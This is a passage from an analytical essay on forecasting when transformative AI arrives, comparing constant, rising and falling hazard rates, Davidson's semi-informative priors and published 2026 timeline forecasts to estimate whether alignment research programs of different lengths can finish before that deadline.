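Letting the events occur in any order cut the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8 to 6.7 percent, a fall of about a third. (The essay calls this an increase at one point, but its figures show a fall.) Alignment finishing in time doesn't account for the whole fall, because Bates acknowledges that quite a lot of the probability moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war or totalitarian rule, which leave no opportunity for an AI catastrophe later. The two risk estimates are also less reliable than the proportional fall between them. In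 the earlier essay, Bates multiplied the survey's average answers and got 18.7 percent for the same risk, almost twice the 9.8 percent that the race model started from.

Bates also fixed the date of AI's invention to see how much it mattered. Moving it from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe, because people had more time to look for a solution. Each year of delay raised the chance of a good outcome by about 0.1 percent, though Bates doubted that the model was sophisticated enough to support such a precise figure.

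Bates lists several weaknesses in the model. It treats alignment as a single discovery, and its definition of success may be too strict, since people might accept a solution that left a small known risk. It assumes that time limits alignment research, when the real limit might be money or expertise. Its governments never change their spending in response to danger. Bates also forced the race into a structure meant for coin flips, to keep the model close to Carlsmith's, and recommends that anyone repeating the work use a simulation designed for events in time.

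Respondents to the survey understood "alignment" in different ways, and some assumed that no other catastrophe would happen first while others didn't. They also had no way to give a range of dates, though some said a single answer couldn't express what they believed. Drawing one respondent's date in each run therefore captures disagreement between people but not each person's doubt about their own answer.

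The survey dates are now largely outdated. By mid-2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was more than twenty years earlier than the survey's median date for a catastrophe. Bates found that accounting for dates made much less difference when the catastrophe came early, because there was then little time to solve alignment first. With current forecasts, the same model would probably show a reduction of less than a third.

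## Choosing a constant, rising or falling hazard rate

Most of the calculations so far assume a constant hazard rate for the deadline, mainly to keep the arithmetic easy. But the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives could rise as companies invest more, and our estimate of it could fall if years pass and AI proves harder to build than expected. For a slow program, the choice between a constant, rising or falling rate can matter more than the median arrival date.

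### From hazard to survival

If h(s) is the hazard rate at time s, the survival function is

S(t) = e^(−H(t)), where H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds.

H(t) is the *cumulative hazard*, the total hazard between now and time t. If the hazard is 0.1 a year for five years and 0.3 a year for the next five, the cumulative hazard over the ten years is 2, the same as with a constant 0.2. The slow program therefore still has a 13.5 percent chance of finishing in time. The fast program's chance rises from 61 to 78 percent, because it finishes while the hazard is still 0.1.

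With a constant hazard, S(t) has the same shape as the discount curve for time lotteries. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), a blog post on how people value delayed rewards, explains that if a promised reward has only a 60 percent chance of arriving, we should value the promise at 60 percent of the reward. Similarly, if a program's success is equally valuable at any time before the deadline, a constant hazard of 0.2 discounts that success by 18 percent for each year the program takes. The slow program takes 7.5 years longer than the fast one, so its chance of finishing before the deadline is about 4.5 times smaller, whether both start today or in five years. If the hazard rises or falls over time, this ratio depends on when the programs start.

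### Three shapes with the same median

The *Weibull distribution* is a common choice for a rising hazard. When its shape parameter is 2, the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to time. For a falling hazard, we can use the curve S(t) = m/(m + t), where m is the median. The table compares both with a constant hazard, using the running example's median of about 3.5 years.

| Hazard | Survival function | Hazard now | Hazard at the median | Hazard at 10 years |
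|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2^(−(t/m)²) | 0 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| Constant | 2^(−t/m) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Falling | m/(m + t) | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Although the median is the same, a program's chance of finishing in time can differ widely:

| Time the program takes | Rising | Constant | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the median | 84% | 71% | 67% |
| The median | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the median | 6% | 25% | 33% |
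| Three times the median | 0.2% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Fast program (2.5 years) | 70% | 61% | 58% |
| Slow program (10 years) | 0.3% | 13.5% | 26% |

The order reverses at the median because all three curves must reach 50 percent there, which requires the same cumulative hazard, about 0.69. The rising hazard accumulates most of this late, so programs that end before the median have a better chance of finishing in time than under the other two. By the median, the rising hazard is twice the constant one and still growing, so long programs have little chance. The falling hazard accumulates most of its share early and adds to it more slowly after that.

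The fast program's chance varies by only 12 percentage points across the three shapes, but the slow program's chance is about 80 times as high under the falling hazard as under the rising one.

### Learning from years of failure

The best-known argument for a falling hazard starts from Laplace's sunrise problem. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of this chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The probability that it rises tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the *rule of succession*. You get the same answer by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the fraction of days on which the sun rose.

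In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson applies the rule to AGI. Each year since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, usually taken as the start of AI research, counts as a failed trial. After 64 failures, the chance of success is 1 in 66 in the next year and about 20 percent by 2036. Davidson rejects this estimate because, in 1956, the rule would also have given a 50 percent chance of building AGI within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten.

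The answer also depends on how long a trial lasts. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists estimating the chance that a region with no earthquake in the past decade will go another decade without one. One treats a decade as a single trial and gets 67 percent, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52 percent. As the trials become shorter, the answer approaches 50 percent. In general, after T years without the event, the chance of t more years without it is T/(T + t), which is the falling curve with T as its median. Applied to AI in 2026, this formula would give even odds of waiting at least another 70 years. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it works poorly when we have good reason to expect a long wait and have watched for only a short time. The formula also uses no information about AI except its age.

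Davidson's own framework lets the forecaster choose how likely the first trial was to succeed. If that chance was 1/N, then after n failures the chance for the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v),

where v is the number of *virtual successes*, the imaginary successes added to the record. This number controls how much failures teach. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the chance starts at 1 in 100. After 100 failures it drops to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

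Davidson chooses the first-trial probability by looking at similar efforts, including a group of 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers set out to reach, with a median completion time of 75 years. He settles on 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. With one virtual success, the 64 failed years reduce the yearly chance only to 1 in 364, which gives about a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

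The number of trials until success follows a *beta-geometric distribution* in this framework. If we knew the chance per trial, the wait would follow a geometric distribution, which is the constant hazard in discrete steps. Because we don't know it, a beta distribution describes our uncertainty about it. With one virtual success, the probability that success comes on trial n is approximately

β / (β + n)²,

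where β = N − 1 is also the median number of trials. Adding up the probabilities of all trials after t gives β/(β + t), the falling curve again.

We can set the hazard anywhere between falling and constant by changing the number of virtual successes. With a median of 3.5 years, the slow program has a 26 percent chance of finishing in time with one virtual success and about 15 percent with ten. As the number grows without limit, the program's chance approaches the 13.5 percent of a constant hazard. Davidson prefers a number between 0.5 and 1, because someone who assumed a constant hazard would learn nothing about the difficulty of AGI even from 10,000 years of failed effort.

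Davidson's dates are not a good guide today because his framework, by design, leaves out how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. Its central estimate in 2021 was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, far below the Metaculus forecast, which has a median of 2030. We can use the shape of Davidson's hazard rate and take the median from a forecast based on more evidence.

### When nobody knows the hazard

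In Davidson's model, the yearly chance of success is constant, but our estimate of it falls over a long wait without success, because the wait suggests that the chance was low all along. The same happens whenever we are unsure of a constant hazard rate.

Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 a year. The slow program's chance of finishing in time is 37 percent if the hazard is 0.1 and 5 percent if it is 0.3, for an average of 21 percent. That is higher than the 13.5 percent that a known hazard of 0.2, the average of the two, would give. After ten years without transformative AI, the hazard would be 88 percent likely to be the lower one, and our estimate of it would have fallen from 0.2 to 0.12.

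A wider spread has a larger effect. In 1998, Sozou worked out what happens when the hazard itself follows an exponential distribution with mean k. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out the result, which averages the survival function over every possible hazard λ:

S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt).

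With a mean hazard of 0.2, the slow program's chance of finishing in time is 1/(1 + 2), or 33 percent. We got the same number earlier by leaving the hazard at 0.2 and giving the program an exponentially distributed completion time averaging 10 years. The results match because the chance depends only on hazard multiplied by duration, so it doesn't matter which of the two varies.

The rise from 13.5 to 33 percent comes partly from uncertainty about the hazard rate and partly from a later median deadline. Sozou's formula is the falling curve with a median of 1/k, so keeping the mean hazard at 0.2 moves the median deadline from 3.5 years to 5. If the median stays at 3.5 years, the chance is 26 percent. The uncertainty therefore adds about 12 percentage points, and the later median adds about 8 more.

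Sozou wanted to explain an apparent mistake in how people and animals value rewards. *Hyperbolic discounting* gives the example that many people would take $50 now over $100 in six months, but would not take $50 in three months over $100 in nine, although the extra wait is six months in both cases. These choices are inconsistent if the hazard is known and constant, but they make sense if it is uncertain, because a deal that has survived three months is probably safer than it first looked.

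Research funders could reasonably make the same switch. Suppose the slow program's success would be worth twice as much as the fast program's, and the hazard is falling with a median of 3.5 years. If both programs start today, the fast one is the better choice, because its 58 percent chance of finishing in time is more than twice the slow one's 26 percent. If neither can start for five years, the fast program's chance falls to 32 percent and the slow one's to 19 percent, and the slow one is better because 32 is less than twice 19. If the deadline hasn't arrived when the five years are up, the hazard is probably lower than it seemed, and the slow program will still be the better choice.

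Economists reached a similar result while studying discount rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asked how to value environmental projects that pay off over centuries when future interest rates are unknown. Weitzman proposed averaging the discount *factors*, which correspond to survival probabilities, instead of the rates. The effective rate then starts at the average and falls toward the lowest rate considered possible, because compounding makes the discount factors from higher rates negligible by comparison. Britain and France have adopted declining discount rates, as Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) note in *Declining Discount Rates*, a paper on whether the United States should do the same.

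Weitzman also derived that, when each possible rate is constant, the effective rate declines per year by the variance of the rates, with each scenario weighted by how much of its value has survived. For hazards of 0.1 and 0.3, the variance is 0.01 at first, so the estimated hazard begins to fall by 0.01 a year. The less sure a forecaster is of the hazard, the faster they should expect the estimate to fall, and if they are nearly sure, they should expect it to stay almost constant.

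The lowest possible hazard rate can be zero. Davidson's central estimate includes a 10 percent initial weight on AGI being impossible, which means a hazard of zero forever. If we gave the other 90 percent to a hazard of 0.2, a program needing 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of finishing in time, almost all of it from the zero-hazard case. Without that case, its chance would be 0.2 percent. However, Weitzman's result weakens if a low rate tends to return to its long-run average. A few slow years in AI would help a 30-year program very little if progress then resumed at its old pace.

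### Reasons to expect a rising hazard

In the comments under *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one reader objected to treating AI research as a series of trials with a constant chance of success. The reader argued that, in hindsight, attempts at any invention had almost no chance until researchers had met the prerequisites, and then success became nearly inevitable. On this view, the hazard rate stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

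Another reader answered that each attempt can be like a lottery ticket. Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials for the filament of a light bulb, and he would have succeeded sooner if he had tried carbonized cotton thread earlier. The critic replied that inventors in ancient Greece could have tried for centuries without making a bulb, and that Edison's search came after nearly a hundred years of work on electric lighting.

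A constant hazard rate fits Edison's search and a rising one fits the century before it, so the choice for a forecast depends on which stage AI has reached. If researchers have most of the ingredients and are looking for the last one, a constant chance per year is reasonable. If they can see the remaining steps and are completing them on schedule, the hazard should rise as they approach the last step.

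Davidson tested the objection with models in which developers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the chance per year starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, their results were within a factor of two of the simpler model's. This happened because the models included no assumption about how many steps remained, so after long enough the next step might always be the last. Someone with good evidence about the remaining steps would not get such similar results.

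Growing investment, another common reason to expect a rising hazard, makes the hazard rise in Davidson's model only if the growth accelerates. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total amount of research done so far, or in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. The central estimate for AGI by 2036 went from 4 percent with calendar years to 8 percent with research effort and 15 percent with computing power, because both inputs were growing quickly. An input that grows by the same percentage every year produces the same number of trials every year, so steady growth makes the hazard higher but doesn't make it rise over time. The hazard falls if growth slows, which must happen eventually because spending on AI can't keep growing faster than the economy forever.

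AI that speeds up AI research could cause that acceleration. If each generation of systems does more of the work of building the next, the steps come faster even with the same budget and number of researchers. This is probably the strongest reason to expect the hazard rate to rise over the next few years.

Confidence in a latest possible date also makes the hazard rise. If transformative AI is certain to arrive within 7 years and equally likely to arrive at any moment before then, the hazard after t years is 1/(7 − t) per year. It starts at 0.14 and reaches 1 after six years, because the remaining probability is spread over less and less time. Under this distribution, the slow program has no chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. Davidson warns against using such a distribution without a good reason for the end date.

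A hazard that rises forever is also hard to believe. Davidson argues against the bell curve that after 500 years of failed effort, we should not become more confident each year that success is near. The same problem appears much sooner in the running example. After 20 years without transformative AI, the rising hazard would give a 91 percent chance that it arrives the next year, although by then most people would suspect that the forecast had been wrong.

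### What a year without arrival teaches

Constant, rising and falling hazard rates differ most clearly in how a forecaster should update as time passes without transformative AI arriving. Each entry below assumes the same initial median of 3.5 years and gives the chance that transformative AI arrives within the next year, followed by the median remaining wait.

| Years without arrival | Rising | Constant | Falling |
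|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6%, 3.5 years | 18%, 3.5 years | 22%, 3.5 years |
| 1 | 16%, 2.6 years | 18%, 3.5 years | 18%, 4.5 years |
| 5 | 47%, 1.1 years | 18%, 3.5 years | 11%, 8.5 years |
| 10 | 70%, 0.6 years | 18%, 3.5 years | 7%, 13.5 years |

Under the falling hazard, each year that passes without transformative AI adds a year to the median remaining wait, so the median arrival date moves two years later. The date moves one year later under the constant hazard and less than a year later under the rising hazard, where the median wait therefore gets shorter.

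Each year that passes without transformative AI improves the slow program's chance of finishing in time under all three shapes, because the program has completed another year of work before the deadline. After five such years, with five years of work left, its chance is 1.3 percent under the rising hazard, 37 percent under the constant one and 63 percent under the falling one. For a new 10-year program starting at that point, the chances are close to zero, 13.5 percent and 46 percent, respectively. A forecaster who assumes a rising hazard would advise against starting the new program, while one who assumes a falling hazard would give it a better chance than if it had started five years earlier.

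One way to choose a shape is to imagine that ten years have passed without transformative AI and ask whether its arrival would then seem closer or further away than it does today. The answer usually depends on what happened in those years. All three columns are based only on whether transformative AI has arrived, but we also see what AI systems can do. If they took over most of AI research during a year in which transformative AI didn't arrive, the hazard should go up. If companies spent far more and their systems barely improved, it should go down, perhaps by more than the falling curve implies.

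### When research that takes decades keeps its value

A more realistic forecast might therefore combine a rising hazard with doubt about whether current methods will work. Suppose these methods have a 60 percent chance of leading to transformative AI, with a rising hazard and a median of 2.5 years. Otherwise they stall, and the hazard is a constant 0.05 a year while researchers look for something new. The overall median is still about 3.4 years. The combined hazard starts at 0.02, peaks at about 0.29 in the third year and falls to 0.05 by the tenth, much like the hazard in Davidson's models with several steps. If five years passed without transformative AI, the probability that current methods had stalled would rise from 40 to 89 percent.

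| Deadline forecast | Fast program (2.5 years) | Slow program (10 years) | A 30-year program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising hazard | 70% | 0.3% | Almost 0% |
| Constant hazard | 61% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Falling hazard | 58% | 26% | 10% |
| Rising hazard with a possible stall | 65% | 24% | 9% |

Under the combined forecast, the slow program's chance of finishing in time is almost as good as under the falling hazard, even though AI progress accelerates in the more likely scenario. Nearly all of that chance comes from the stall scenario. If the probability of a stall were 10 percent instead of 40, the slow program's chance would be 6 percent and the 30-year program's would be 2 percent. The 30-year program's chance also depends on the hazard staying very low after a stall. If that hazard were 0.1 a year instead of 0.05, the 30-year program's chance would drop from 9 to 2 percent, and the slow program's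 from 24 to 15 percent.

Research that needs decades at today's speed therefore has a meaningful chance of finishing in time only if AI progress has a substantial chance of stalling for decades. Someone who thinks such a stall is very unlikely can't justify the program by choosing a falling hazard rate, because that choice also assumes a substantial chance of a long wait.

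## Using published forecasts and testing their tails

Forecasters who publish a date for transformative AI rarely publish a full survival function. Most give a median, some add a range, and a few give only a year. The slow program's chance of finishing in time depends on the probability that AI arrives more than 10 years from now, and published forecasts usually give the least detail about that period.

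### Forecasts as they stood in late 2026

Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given only a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The group changed its mind mainly because of a new estimate of how fast Anthropic is advancing, made by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

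Other forecasters moved in the same direction that month. For example, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project has moved its forecast a little too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

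Ord's forecast is much wider, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away. That leaves a 10 percent chance on each side. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that Ord still held this view in July 2026, though he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

An expert panel expected still later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. In mid-2026, the Metaculus community's median for the first general AI system was November 2030, close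 to the early end of this spread.

Surveys of AI researchers are older. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median answer was about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

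### From a few percentiles to a survival function

Four steps turn forecasts like these into S(t):

1. Write down the event, the date of the forecast and any condition attached to it.
2. Turn each percentile into a point on the curve. A 10 percent chance of arrival by mid-2029 means that S is 90 percent at that date.
3. If the dates assume that the event happens at all, multiply each chance of arrival by the chance that it does.
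4. Choose a curve to fill the gaps between the points.

The third step, converting conditional chances into overall ones, is easy to miss. The expert panel's 25 percent chance by 2039 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gives an 80 percent chance. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore 80 percent of 25 percent, or 20 percent. The overall chances by 2050 and 2065 are 40 and 60 percent, so the overall median is about 2057, seven years later than the survey's headline date of 2050. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the median answers to two separate questions.

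The fourth step requires judgment. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each published three percentiles for the Automated Coder milestone. Lifland's median was January 2030, and his 90th percentile was October 2070. To find the slow program's chance of finishing in time, we need S at the end of 2036, about 6.9 years after that median.

One method assumes a constant hazard between the two dates. S falls from 50 to 10 percent in 40.75 years, so the hazard is ln(5)/40.75, or about 0.04 a year, and

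S(10) = 0.5 × e^(−0.04 × 6.9) = 38%.

The other method uses a lognormal curve. Counting from August 2026, the median is 3.4 years away and the 90th percentile is 44.2 years away. On a log scale, these two points are 1.28 standard deviations apart, so σ is ln(44.2/3.4)/1.28, or 2.0. The end of 2036 is 10.3 years from August 2026, which is ln(10.3/3.4)/2.0, or 0.55 standard deviations, above the median. This gives a 29 percent chance of arrival after 2036. Both curves match everything Lifland published, but they differ by 9 percentage points on this chance, which is the number that matters to the slow program.

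Surveys have the same problem on a larger scale. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone. An analyst has to fit a distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions, and both steps involve judgment.

In the table below, a range means the two methods disagree. "Under" and "over" mark dates where the forecast only sets a limit. The Metaculus row assumes the published range of March 2028 to October 2036 covers the middle half of the probability. The columns are counted from December 2026 and correspond to mid-2029 and the ends of 2031, 2036 and 2046.

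| Forecast | Event | S(2.5) | S(5) | S(10) | S(20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 17–18% | Under 10% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 47–49% | 33–40% | 21–27% | 12–13% |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 57% | 41–46% | 29–38% | 19–26% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that beats top experts | Under 65% | Under 65% | Under 65% | Under 65% |
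| Metaculus, mid-2026 | First general AI system | 61–62% | 43–44% | 25% | Under 25% |
| Ord, July 2026 | Transformative AI | 90% | 80% | 55–56% | 37–43% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI | 95–99% | 91–96% | 84–86% | 66% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% | 50% |
| Running example | The deadline | 61% | 37% | 14% | 2% |

The mid-2026 and August forecasts also put some probability on dates that have since passed. Dividing each entry by S at today's date would correct this and raise each by at most about a tenth.

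If each event were the deadline, the S(10) column would show the slow program's chance of finishing in time, and the S(2.5) column would show the fast program's. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland work together, forecast the same event and have medians only 26 months apart. But their 90th percentiles range from April 2030 to October 2070, so the slow program's chance could be anywhere from almost nothing to 38 percent. Using only Halstead's median, January 2029, and assuming a constant hazard would put the slow program's chance at 4 percent instead of 21 to 27 percent.

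The Metaculus forecast nearly matches the running example at 2.5 years but gives the slow program a 25 percent chance instead of 14. The November forecast gives only one point, an S of 35 to 65 percent at the end of 2027. A constant hazard fitted to that point would give the slow program at most a 2 percent chance, but a forecaster could accept the same point and still put a quarter of the probability after 2036.

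### Different events under similar names

The rows of the table forecast different events. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the gap to full automation requiring companies to deploy the AI as well as build it.

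The expert panel's definition of AGI is also demanding. AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor, and more than half of the panel must agree that AGI exists. AI might be able to take over well before meeting all these conditions, so the panel's 84 to 86 percent probably overstates the slow program's chance. The Automated Coder rows may understate it, because a theory of how to align superintelligence could still be useful after AI takes over coding.

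Mowshowitz lists six events that people might mean by "timelines", including the point of no return and the death of everyone. Of the forecasts in the table, only Ord's is explicitly for the date by which people need to have solved alignment. Anyone using another forecast first has to estimate the time between the forecast event and the program's deadline.

### The argument for a wide distribution

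Writing for Forethought, Ord argues that people should spread their probability widely instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed people from different fields, with different evidence, disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Someone with a narrow forecast must believe that few of the others see the matter more clearly, which is hard to justify when nobody can judge all the arguments.

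Many of these experts also have wide distributions of their own. In the forecast that Ord discusses, Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, thought 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts, but gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divides this forecast by American presidential terms, and 24 percent of the probability falls after January 2037. If matching top experts were the deadline, Kokotajlo would at that time have given the slow program a chance well above the running example's 14 percent.

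Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He also guesses that when someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to have an impact, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

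The guess is reasonable given Ord's distribution, which gives a one-year project about a 97 percent chance of finishing in time, a five-year project 80 percent, and a ten-year project 56 percent. To be the better choice, a five-year project therefore has to be only 1.2 times as valuable as the one-year project, and a ten-year project 1.7 times. Under the running example's hazard of 0.2, those figures rise to 2.2 and 6. In the July interview, Ord accepted that a five-year project might lose as much as 50 percent of its value, but thought a project with 10 or 100 times the impact would easily make up for that.

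When experts disagree about timelines, how much probability to put on late dates depends on how reliable each expert is. Averaging their forecasts equally makes sense if they are about equally reliable. If those with long timelines have a worse record, their forecasts should count for less, which moves the average toward early dates.

### The evidence for short timelines

Recent forecasting records favor the people who expected fast progress. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September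 2026.

The expert panel with the late AGI dates made a similar error when it forecast METR's *time horizon*, the time a human expert would need for software tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, their medians were November 2027 and January 2030. The November update used several simple extrapolations to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. A linear extrapolation of recent progress in *research taste*, the ability to choose and interpret experiments, gave the second half of 2027, and one based on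 self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028.

These extrapolations estimate when the milestone would arrive if a recent trend continued, but not how likely the trend is to continue. Ord's reasons for a late date are mostly reasons the trend might not continue. Companies can't keep raising spending on chips at the recent rate. Nobody knows how many more abilities AI will need after it masters the current benchmarks. The largest recent gains are in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer and AI can practice by trial and error, but most other work has no such check. Further conceptual breakthroughs may also be necessary.

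The mathematical results of autumn 2026 weaken the last of these reasons, because they make it harder to argue that AI can't produce new ideas. The results hardly affect the argument about checkable answers, since a proof is one of the easiest things to check. Forecasters were also right about some slower changes. Todd notes that most expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and it has had little.

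We can check forecasts of the next benchmark score and of company revenue against results from the past 18 months, but we can't yet check forecasts made in 2026 for the years after 2036. A good short-term record is some reason to trust a person's long-term forecast, but it is indirect evidence.

### A mixture of a short and a long wait

We can represent both possibilities with a *mixture* of a short wait and a long one, like the earlier forecast with a possible stall but with a constant hazard in each part. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that current trends continue, with a hazard of 0.5 a year, and a 30 percent chance that they break, with a hazard of 0.03. Then

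S(t) = 0.7 × e^(−0.5t) + 0.3 × e^(−0.03t).

At 10 years, the first term is 0.7 × 0.0067, or 0.5 percent, and the second is 0.3 × 0.741, or 22.2 percent, so the slow program has about a 23 percent chance of finishing in time. The long component contributes 98 percent of that chance. At 2.5 years, the first term is 20 percent and the second is 28 percent, so the fast program has a 48 percent chance.

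The median deadline in this mixture is 2.3 years away, compared with 3.5 in the running example. Switching to the mixture lowers the fast program's chance of finishing in time from 61 to 48 percent but raises the slow program's from 14 to 23 percent. The mixture is not an unusual forecast. Its chances that transformative AI has not arrived by 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 years are 48, 32, 23 and 16 percent, close to Halstead's row in the table.

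Changing one number at a time shows which assumptions matter to each program:

| Change to the mixture | Slow program's chance | Fast program's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 48% |
| Short component's hazard doubled to 1 | 22% | 34% |
| Short component's hazard halved to 0.25 | 28% | 65% |
| Long component's hazard doubled to 0.06 | 17% | 46% |
| Long component's weight halved to 15% | 12% | 38% |
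| Long component's weight raised by half to 45% | 34% | 58% |

Doubling the short component's hazard moves that component's median from 17 months to 8, a change most people would find dramatic. This lowers the fast program's chance of finishing in time by 14 percentage points but the slow program's by less than one, because the slow program already had almost no chance of finishing in time under the short component. Halving the long component's weight nearly halves the slow program's chance. That chance is close to the weight multiplied by e^(−10h), where h is the long component's hazard, so it can hardly exceed the weight.

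The slow program's chance therefore depends mostly on the tail, which is the part of the forecast with the least evidence behind it. Studying every benchmark result from the past year could give a forecaster a much better estimate of the short component's hazard, but it would barely change the slow program's chance.

News about AI affects the slow program's chance of finishing in time mainly by changing the weight of the long component. Suppose someone starts with the mixture above and decides that the events of 2026 were three times as likely if current trends continue as if they break. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favor of a short wait rise from 7:3 to 21:3. The long component's weight therefore falls from 30 to 12.5 percent, and the program's chance falls from 23 to 10 percent. If the events were equally likely either way, the program's chance should stay at 23 percent, however impressive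 they were.

Ord and the AI Futures Project could agree about when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive if progress continued at its current rate, and still disagree about whether to fund a 10-year program. They might differ on how likely progress is to stall, and for how long. Mowshowitz similarly considers any plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

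### Reporting a range

Because the tail is so uncertain, a single percentage looks more precise than it is. It is better to report a central estimate and a range, and to name the assumption responsible for most of the range. To calculate these, one can choose low, central and high values for the weight and hazard of the long component, then recalculate with the values that are worst and best for the program.

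| Assumptions about the long component | Slow program's chance | Fast program's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 15%, hazard 0.06 | 9% | 37% |
| Weight 30%, hazard 0.03 | 23% | 48% |
| Weight 45%, hazard 0.015 | 39% | 59% |

The fast program's highest value is 1.6 times its lowest, while the slow program's is more than four times its lowest. If the short component's hazard is also uncertain, the fast program's range should be wider, because its chance depends on that hazard too.

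The best single number for a decision is the average of the survival probabilities, weighted by how much we trust each forecast. With equal weights, the three Automated Coder forecasts give the slow program a 17 to 25 percent chance of finishing before that milestone. The result is a range because Kokotajlo's 10-year figure could be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, and because the two ways of filling the gaps produce different figures for Halstead and Lifland. Averaging the medians first would discard the late dates that provide most of the slow program's chance.

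It also makes sense to report a separate range for each event, so that readers can see where the forecasts disagree about the same event. Combining the Automated Coder forecasts with the expert panel's would give the slow program anywhere from a nearly 0 to an 86 percent chance of finishing in time, and much of that spread would come from the different definitions of the event. For the mixture above, the report might read: "The slow program has about a 23 percent chance of finishing before the deadline. The plausible range is 9 to 39 percent, depending mainly on how likely AI progress is to stall for a decade or more."

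## Allowing for causes that move both dates

The estimates so far treat the program's completion date and the deadline as independent, but both depend on some of the same things, such as how much money people put into AI and how hard learning systems are to understand. If these causes mostly move the two dates in the same direction, the dates have a *positive correlation*, so futures with an early deadline also tend to have an early completion. If they mostly move the dates in opposite directions, the correlation is negative.

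### Common causes and their signs

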